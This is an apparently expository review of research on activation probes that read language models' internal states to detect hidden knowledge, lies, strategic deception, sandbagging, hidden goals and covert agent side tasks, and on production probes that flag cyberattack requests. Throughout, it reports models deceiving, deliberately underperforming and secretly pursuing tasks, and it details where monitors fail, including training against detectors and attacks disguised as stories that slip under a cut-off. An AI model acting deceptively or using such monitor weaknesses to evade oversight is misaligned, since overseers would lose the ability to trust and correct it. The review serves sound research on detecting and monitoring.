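They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used another language model to mark them. The probe ranked answers better than all three external methods for every model and type of question. On average its score was 40% higher than that of the best external method, a gap equivalent to ranking, for example, 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama.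 In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, it was 12.5%.

For 56% of the questions, all of the model's 1,000 answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer, and in 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one. Luck may account for some of these cases. The Volvo question had only four distinct wrong answers, so random scores would put a single right answer first one time in five. Luck is a much less likely explanation for questions with dozens of wrong answers. Differences in form, such as a fuller name, could also have helped the probe, because the added answers came from a database and the model wrote the wrong ones.

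Gekhman and colleagues took more care than most to stop the probe from learning the answers. No subject or answer in the training questions appeared in the test questions. They also trained classifiers on the words of the questions and answers, and on the model's initial word representations, before any layer had processed them. These classifiers were over 95% accurate on the training data but only 49% to 51% accurate on new questions, where guessing gives 50%, while the probe reached 64%. The probe's accuracy therefore depended on something the model had computed, since the training facts alone did not help.

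The probe might also take a shortcut by detecting which answer the model assigned a higher probability. This would separate correct from incorrect answers in the training data, where the correct answer was always the model's first choice and the incorrect one came from sampling that favoured unusual answers. But a probe that did only this would rank answers about as well as the model's probabilities do, and this probe ranked them better. It also ranked "BMW" fifth, although the model gave that answer a probability of 0.761.

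The practical gain was small. The model's first choice was right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the samples wherever the model had not produced it, the answer with the highest probe score was right 32.0% of the time. An overseer can't add answers that nobody knows, so most of this improvement isn't available in practice.

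### How much is already in the output

Researchers had noticed earlier that probes were often more accurate than a model's answers, and some took this as a sign that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined the disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For GPT-J, accuracy was:

| Method | General yes-or-no questions | Science exam questions | Factual claims |
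|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Linear probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

If the model knew the truth but expressed something else, the probe should often be confidently right where the model is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues call this pattern "deception", without attributing intention to the model, and found many such cases only among the factual claims. More often, the model was confidently wrong where the probe was unsure, or the two methods did well on different questions. Their strengths on different questions explain why averaging them helped, and also mean that the probe missed some of what the model could express.

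The comparison also favoured the probe because it had trained on many labelled examples, while the model had to answer without any. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions with correct answers, its answers were more accurate than the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on science questions and 4.0 points on factual claims, but less accurate by 1.7 points on general questions. Much of the probe's apparent advantage may therefore have come from learning the task. However, fine-tuning adjusted many more weights than training the probe did, so this comparison is also uneven.

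Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a simpler reason for a model to answer worse than its probe. They gave models premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest each differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, answered "YES" every time.

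A model chooses its next word by giving each candidate a score, called a logit. The margin is the logit for "YES" minus the logit for "NO", and a model restricted to these two words answers "YES" whenever the margin is above 0. Suppose valid conclusions have margins around 5 and invalid ones around 3. The model then answers "YES" to all of them, although a cut-off of 4 would separate them. This was Qwen3-0.6B's main problem, and Villuri and colleagues largely corrected it by fitting one new cut-off, which they always tested on logical structures absent from the fitting data:

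| Model | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy with fitted cut-off | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

(The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's mainly because 113 of them contained neither "YES" nor "NO".)

The margin is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so it is a linear probe whose weights come from the model instead of from labels. Those weights can't encode answers supplied by a researcher, and fitting a cut-off adds only one number. The model also runs this algorithm whenever it answers. For the two larger models, a probe trained with labels added only about 0.01 to the AUROC. Four worked examples in the prompt raised the small model's accuracy to 81.4%, almost the same effect as the new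 cut-off.

The probe also relied on cues other than logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, which are needed to judge whether the conclusion follows, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, presumably because many invalid conclusions sounded implausible. When the invalid conclusion used the same words but swapped two roles, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The model was therefore checking the argument in those cases, but much of the probe's overall score came from cues that were easier to detect than validity.

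Villuri and colleagues conclude that most so-called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. This holds for their logic task, but a bad cut-off can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because Gekhman and colleagues measured only the ranking of answers, which doesn't change when a cut-off moves. One of the external methods in *Inside-Out* was also nearly the same as the margin, since it compared the model's probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect". However, the model had to express its judgement as "A" or "B", and Villuri and colleagues found that with arbitrary letters Qwen3-4B's margin could have an AUROC of 0.03, which is almost perfectly inverted. Asking for words such as "YES" or "NO" might therefore have revealed more of what the models in *Inside-Out* could express. *Inside-Out* defines hidden knowledge as requiring the probe to beat every external method, but it tested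 only three.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared activations mainly with one external method. They computed a difference-of-means direction from the right and wrong answers to 50 multiple-choice questions. To answer a new question, they chose the option whose activation lay furthest along this direction. On the science questions in the ARC-Challenge benchmark, this raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 44.4% to 66.5%. Across five models, accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points on factual benchmarks and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA.

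The external method, log-probability scoring, rates each option by how likely the model is to write its exact words after the question. A correct answer with unusual wording can therefore score low, and the model is never asked to judge the options. Gekhman and colleagues found that asking a model to judge each answer always worked better than scoring answers by their probability. The comparison may therefore overstate how much the activations add to what the model can express. The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, but its true answers may share a style, such as denying a popular belief, and 50 labelled questions might be enough to fit a direction to that style. This could explain why a direction fitted to ARC-Challenge did not transfer to TruthfulQA, although Armstrong and colleagues think the models represent the two kinds of correctness separately.

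### Removing the model's confidence

Another way to compare a probe with the output is to remove statistically whatever the two share. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, did this with partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related once a third is held fixed. If x is the probe's score, y is the model's error and z is its confidence, the partial correlation is

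(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)],

where r_xy is the ordinary correlation between x and y. Suppose that r_xy is 0.5, r_xz is 0.6 and r_yz is 0.7 (with the signs arranged so that all three are positive). The partial correlation is then (0.5 − 0.42)/(0.8 × 0.714), or about 0.14. The probe seemed to predict errors fairly well, but most of its success came from detecting confidence.

Carmichael correlated the ranks of these quantities while controlling for the probability of the model's most likely next token and the length of the activation vector. In GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, the controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, with a range of 43.8% to 75.8%.

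The probes in this study predicted a model's loss on the next token of a text, and Carmichael explicitly excludes semantic truth from the claim. Loss is closely tied to confidence by definition, because it depends on the probability the model gave the token. The 60.3% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of a truth probe's success comes from confidence. It is still a good reason to run the same control on truth probes, since a model's confidence in a statement is often correlated with the statement's truth.

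The signal that remained after the controls differed greatly between models. In the Pythia family, whose members were trained in the same way, the partial correlation was about 0.10 for models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and 0.21 to 0.38 for the others. One of the models with the weaker correlation had a readable signal early in training but lost it later, even as its predictions improved. In models where the signal survived, a probe trained on encyclopaedia text and allowed to flag 20% of answers caught about one in eight of the confident question-answering errors that a monitor of output confidence missed. An overseer who finds a useful probe for one model can't assume that the same method will add anything for another.

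*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much activations add to information from the output by combining the two. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, the activations raised the AUROC by 0.0016 for one model and 0.0040 for another. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.0289 and 0.0596. The gains on the first task were small partly because there was little room to improve. For one of the models, the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98. A probe that scores very well on such a task may have learned little more than which identifiers appear in the database.

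### Reading another model's activations

If a probe on Llama's activations predicts Gemma's mistakes as well as a probe on Gemma's own activations does, the Gemma probe's accuracy is not evidence of anything specific to Gemma. Gemma may still have the knowledge, since two models trained on similar text may know the same facts. But to report one model's knowledge, a probe has to respond when that model knows something and another doesn't.

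Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with three models of similar size. Their probes read the activations at the end of a question, before the model answered, and predicted whether the answer would be correct. The probes therefore evaluate the statement "this model will answer correctly" rather than a claim about the world. For each model, Ashuach and colleagues compared a probe on its own activations with probes on the other models' activations, all trained on labels for whether that model answered correctly.

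On the full test sets, probes on a model's own activations usually predicted its success no better than probes on another model's. Models of similar size tend to succeed on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe can therefore predict one model's success by detecting that a question is easy, or that the other model can answer it. Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on all the questions but then tested them only on those that exactly one of the two models answered correctly.

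The table shows the AUROC of the model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers, after they added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B. TriviaQA contains factual questions and MATH contains mathematical ones:

| Model whose answers are predicted | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
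| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

On factual disagreements, a model's own activations had a small but statistically significant advantage in most cases. The advantage was absent in early layers and grew in later ones, which is consistent with the model gradually retrieving a fact from memory. In mathematics, the model's own activations had no consistent advantage at any depth. A problem's difficulty there may depend more on the problem itself, which every model can read, than on what a particular model remembers.

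These probes predicted poorly on the questions where the models disagreed. Ashuach and colleagues also report each advantage as a share of the gap between the other model's probe and a perfect AUROC of 1. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the advantage of 0.034 is 6.8% of that gap, so the other model's probe had an AUROC of about 0.50 and Gemma's own probe scored about 0.53. At its best layer, Gemma's probe reached about 0.56. By the same calculation, Llama's own probe was close to 0.50, and its advantage came from the other probe doing slightly worse than guessing.

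The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. In training, Gemma usually succeeds when Llama does, so a probe on Llama's activations learns to predict Gemma's success from signs that Llama will succeed. On the disagreements, those signs lead to wrong predictions, since Gemma fails whenever Llama succeeds. Part of the measured advantage may therefore come from the outside probe's errors. If so, the size of the advantage is a poor measure of how much information Gemma's probe can read. The result still supports the idea that activations contain model-specific information, because Llama's activations could cause these errors only if they contained some information about Llama's own success.

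Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to a list of its names and nouns, then trained probes on the activations for that list. On factual questions, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. A probe may therefore predict success mainly because the question mentions someone famous.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran a related test without probes and found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Qwen learned to predict Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did, and vice versa. Together, these studies support at most a small advantage from reading a model's own activations, limited to facts that models remember differently.

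### Recall or truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, whether or not it is true. They distinguish two kinds of hallucination, meaning a false answer that the model presents as fact. An unassociated hallucination has no basis in what the model learned, as when it invents a birthplace for someone it has never encountered. An associated hallucination comes from a strong but misleading connection, as when a model might give the city where a scientist worked as the scientist's birthplace because the scientist and the city are often mentioned together.

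Cheang and colleagues found that unassociated hallucinations formed distinct clusters in the activations and were easy to detect. The activations for associated hallucinations largely overlapped with those for correct answers, and standard detection methods failed on them. A probe's false-alarm rate can therefore be low on invented answers but much higher on common misconceptions. People are also most likely to share the model's error, and label it as true, when it is a common misconception.

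*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this. When a model declines to answer, its activations must contain whatever produced the refusal. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. In that study, activations predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better than the best predictor based on features of the prompt, and 2.5 points worse on questions about obscure subjects.

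The results in *Inside-Out* fit this account less easily. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions the model could answer, and each training pair contained two answers to the same question. A probe that detected only whether the model recognised the subject would give both answers the same score. A probe could still succeed by detecting which answer was more strongly associated with the subject, but in the Volvo example theirs ranked "BMW" below both correct answers, although its association with "B58" was strong enough to dominate the model's output. Researchers could find out how often this happens by applying the same ranking test to questions chosen because they produce associated hallucinations, where the most familiar answer is wrong.

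## Lie detectors and monitors in use: acting on a probe's answer

An overseer who wants to act on a probe's answer needs a rule that links the answer to an action, such as stopping the model. Epistemic logic has a theory of such rules, which shows how a probe's errors lead to wrong actions. Most of the probes built to guide such actions are lie detectors.

### Programs that test for knowledge

A knowledge-based program contains instructions that refer to what an agent knows. One instruction for a monitor might be:

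if the overseer knows that the model is lying, stop the model.

A computer can't run this instruction directly, because knowledge is defined by comparing the actual situation with all the others that the overseer can't distinguish from it. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* points out that a record of one run doesn't generally settle whether an agent followed such a program, since what the agent knew depends on which other runs were possible. Halpern and colleagues therefore propose algorithmic programs, which test the answer of the agent's knowledge algorithm instead:

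if A("the model is lying", ℓ) = "Yes", stop the model.

The new program inherits the algorithm's errors. An unsound "Yes" can stop an honest model, and a "?" or a wrong "No" can let a lie through. Halpern and colleagues give an example from computer networks, where designers say that machine A should stop sending a message once it knows that machine B has received it. In practice, A keeps sending the message until B acknowledges it, even if a third machine has already sent A something that was possible only after B received the message. A therefore sends a few unnecessary messages. A monitor that similarly fails to use available information may miss a lie.

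*Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) states when concrete tests can replace a program's knowledge tests without loss. Each concrete test must be equivalent to the knowledge test it replaces, in the system that results from running the program with the concrete tests. The choice of system matters because a monitor can change the behaviour it monitors. For example, training a model against a lie detector can make it more honest or merely better at evading the detector.

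### What a lie detector has to compute

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define a knowing falsehood as a reply that asserts at least one statement the model believes to be false. Whether the statement is actually false doesn't matter. The capital of Australia is Canberra, and a model asked about it might be in any of these positions:

| The model believes | The model states | Is the statement true? | Knowing falsehood? |
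|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | No |
| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | Yes |

A perfect detector of truth would get the last two rows wrong, while a perfect detector of the model's beliefs would get all three right.

To label examples, researchers need evidence of what the model believes, and Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds. The context may clearly establish the fact, as when a tool has just reported it. The model may give a different answer once researchers remove the pressure to lie. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact. In the first case, anyone who reads the whole transcript can detect the falsehood without a probe. In the other two, an honest model and a dishonest one may give the same reply, so a probe could provide information that the transcript doesn't contain.

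### A probe for strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on two simple datasets, one of role-playing scenarios and one of instruction pairs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that each pair places the same factual statement after two different prompts, one asking the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. The probe has to detect which prompt preceded the statement. It doesn't read the last five tokens, which often settle whether the statement is true. Because both classes contain the same statements, such a probe detects at best an intention to deceive, not whether a statement is true.

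Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a cut-off that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. They still considered this not good enough for a robust defence against deception.

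Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary of the same study, gives reasons for caution. The probe scored ordinary chat much lower, so it may partly detect text related to deception, whether or not the model is deceiving. It also fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore probably understates the rate for honest answers in suspicious situations, which are the ones an overseer most needs to clear. GPT-4o, reading only the transcript, did about as well as the best probes, so these tests don't show that the probes found anything a reader would miss.

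Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the experiment in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the cut-off. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses. If lies are rare, most of the probe's alarms would be false at either hit rate, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed.

An August 2026 replication used three of the original datasets and five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes tested on new examples from their training dataset had a mean AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. When probes were tested on a dataset they weren't trained on, the mean across 30 tests was 0.468. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on deliberate underperformance had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273, so they usually ranked deceptive answers as more honest than honest ones.

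This replication doesn't refute the original result, because the small models were reading answers that the 70B model had written. A small model may not know the right answer to a question that the larger one deliberately got wrong, in which case its activations contain no lie to detect. Yet probes trained on the underperformance dataset separated its two classes almost perfectly, even on the smallest model. These probes had probably found a shortcut in the text, so high scores on this dataset are weak evidence of lie detection in any model.

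### Liars' Bench and identical denials

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, covers a wider range of lies. According to Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, it has 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, all written by the four open models under test. On most of the datasets, probes trained on instruction pairs had a balanced accuracy near chance. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.)

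Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested several kinds of probe on four of the datasets, using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The AUROC of ordinary logistic regression at two depths in the network was:

| What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same dataset, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is an AI | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
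| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

More complex probes did no better on average. The probes in the last column had labels from half of the dataset they were tested on, and they read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. Their success shows that something separates lies from honest answers in each dataset, but it may be something other than the lying itself. For Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in the last dataset are denials of knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues found that checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations.

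They therefore compared replies with exactly the same wording, "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. To find a direction that might separate the lies from the honest replies, they wrote the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They then took the difference of means between the two groups. This method tests what the model knows and needs no examples of lies.

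On two of the four models, the direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials better than nearly all random directions did. It narrowly did so on a third model, but not on the fourth. This is modest evidence that a linear direction can track whether a model knows an answer, even when its denial is worded the same either way. But the questions still differed, and a text classifier could tell the answerable training questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, so the direction might partly reflect what kind of question the model had read. It was also weak as a practical detector. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model.

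### Models that verifiably believe otherwise

A lie detector can also fail a test because the model being tested isn't lying. As with planted knowledge, a model trained to make false statements may come to believe them, or may repeat them by reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new models that reveal their beliefs in their written reasoning but deny them in their replies. One, trained to believe that its user is a woman, uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French. When asked the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the user is female and then replies that it has no information. Detectors that read activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85 when the original models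 lied on instruction, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained liars. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the liars had been chosen for revealing their beliefs there. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this selection is circular, since proving that a model has a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses of a detector. The first is as one of several tools in an investigation, where it can be useful even if it only detects general misbehaviour. The second is to support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". They conclude that the second use is well out of reach for the methods they tested.

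Hollinsworth and colleagues have since obtained much better results in the same hidden-goal setting. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources, nearly all of them about falsehoods that the context exposes. Their strongest probe is a small transformer, not a linear probe, and combines activations from many tokens and six layers. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them was lying. With the written reasoning removed, the probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Using a cut-off chosen on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and raised false alarms on 3% of the honest denials.

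This is the strongest evidence so far that a probe can detect lies the transcript doesn't reveal. A probe this complex can do a lot of computation of its own, but it couldn't have worked out the answer from text that was the same for both models. It also hadn't been trained mainly on cases like these. However, it might be detecting only that a model is familiar with the goal, which would be enough to tell these two models apart but wouldn't establish that the one familiar with the goal was lying.

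The same probes can monitor actions. After each step an AI agent takes, the overseer adds the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compares the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". If the agent has secretly started another task, "No" is a lie. In one set of simulated tasks, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that was given only the agent's actions. The comparison may favour the probe, because the agent had instructions to pursue the secret task and the language model wasn't given those instructions. But detecting the instructions wouldn't have been enough, since steps the agent took before starting the secret task counted as harmless.

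### Varied training and specialised probes

The quantity and variety of training data may explain why these newer probes succeed. Von Klinski and colleagues show how much the choice of examples matters even for a linear probe. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer questions as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and defined a lie as anything that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. The instruction-pair probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.862 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. When true and false answers both followed the character's prompt, its AUROC was only 0.438, apparently because it had relied on the prompt.

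Another test checked whether the probes tracked truth or obedience. A prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, so "(13)" was correct but disobedient, and "[11]" was obedient but wrong. Nearly all the earlier probes ranked the obedient falsehoods as more truthful than the disobedient truths. von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on simple facts, including examples where the prompt called for the wrong answer. This probe made no ranking errors on the obedience test and had an AUROC of 0.976 when all the answers followed the character's prompt. The first result is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove that confusion, but the second is real transfer. They expect other confusions to remain. On Gemma 4, one earlier probe did almost perfectly on all their tests for specific confusions but scored only 0.171 with the character's prompt.

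Natarajan and colleagues recommend specialised probes instead of a general one. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the layer or the factual statements did. They then wrote pairs for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure:

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC on ten datasets |
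|---|---|
| Original instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best specialised pair for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each pair by its score on the test data. Some of the gain would appear even if the pairs differed only by chance. They report that specialised probes often beat the original on synthetic data when the kind of deception was known in advance. An overseer who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect has no way to choose among the many algorithms.

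*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by Anthropic researchers and their collaborators, suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to probes. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer the question "Did you lie?" about their own transcripts, so the detecting algorithm was the model's own. On the kinds of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Training on a wider mixture didn't help. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with only simple prompts.

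The labels may be part of the cause. Hopkins and colleagues first asked each model a question neutrally, then asked again under pressure and looked for contradictions. Another language model reviewed the labels with full information and changed about a quarter of them. In some cases, the model may not have known that it was saying something false. For example, researchers taught models to prefer answers marked with a star, and the models then justified a wrong starred answer without mentioning the star. If the part of the network that writes the explanation has no information about why the model chose the answer, the explanation is made up but isn't a lie. A detector trained to call it a lie would have to learn some other feature of the text.

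### Misleading truths

Even a perfect lie detector would miss deception that involves no false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, cites the American court case of Samuel Bronston. Asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. The answer was true but falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

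Berger wrote an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth for each of 97 questions. For "What is the diet of a hippopotamus?", the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Given two examples, Gemma-2-9b chose the misleading truth for 74 questions and Llama-3.1-8B for 67, while Mistral-7B mostly failed to do so. Berger then trained truth probes on ordinary true and false statements, either alone or as answers in a short dialogue, and measured how often they classified each kind of answer as false:

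| Model and training | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, statements alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, statements alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, statements alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |

Berger treats a high figure in the third column as a success, since the goal is to catch deception. For a truth probe it is an error rate, because the misleading answers are true. A sound truth probe would flag none of them, so making a truth probe sounder would make it worse at catching this kind of deception. The dialogue-trained probes may have learned something about deceptiveness, as Berger suggests, or may have learned to detect answers that don't fit their questions. The experiment didn't include harmless but irrelevant true answers, which would distinguish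 these explanations.

Berger proposes looking for the model's representation of what its listener believes. A deception detector would then have to determine that the model expects its reply to make the listener believe ψ, and that the model believes ψ is false. In Bronston's case, ψ is the claim that he never had a Swiss account, which his answer doesn't state. The overseer would therefore need a way to find the right ψ before any probe could test it.

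### Probes in a commercial system

Some probes are already in commercial use for a task easier than detecting whether a model is lying, which is identifying what a user wants. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They read the model's activations on the user's input. A second language model could also classify each request, but running it every time is expensive. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much because it uses activations the first model has already computed.

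A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens failed on long inputs. Suppose ten harmful tokens score 8 each, every other token scores −1, and the cut-off is 0. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the average is 3.5 and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is −0.91 and it doesn't. Taking the highest score instead finds the harmful passage, but a long input also gives harmless tokens many more chances to set off an alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages within windows of ten tokens, giving some tokens more weight than others, and then takes the highest average. Its errors compare with those of other methods as follows:

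| Method | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless inputs | False alarms, multi-turn security questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the input | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

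(In a multi-turn attack, the user begins harmlessly and makes the harmful request over several messages.)

To prepare probes for deployment, Kramár and colleagues combined scores in a better way and trained on several kinds of input, including harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that performed best on separate data. When choosing the cut-off, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. Training directly on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

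Kramár and colleagues also tested a system with two cut-offs, which has the three answers of a knowledge algorithm. A score below the lower cut-off lets the request through, a score above the upper one blocks it, and a score in between, which corresponds to "?", sends it to a slower language model that decides. The combination sent on about 8% of requests and made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty was large. But an attack that scores below the lower cut-off never reaches the language model. When they had another model disguise attacks as stories, the selected probe on its own missed 42% of them.
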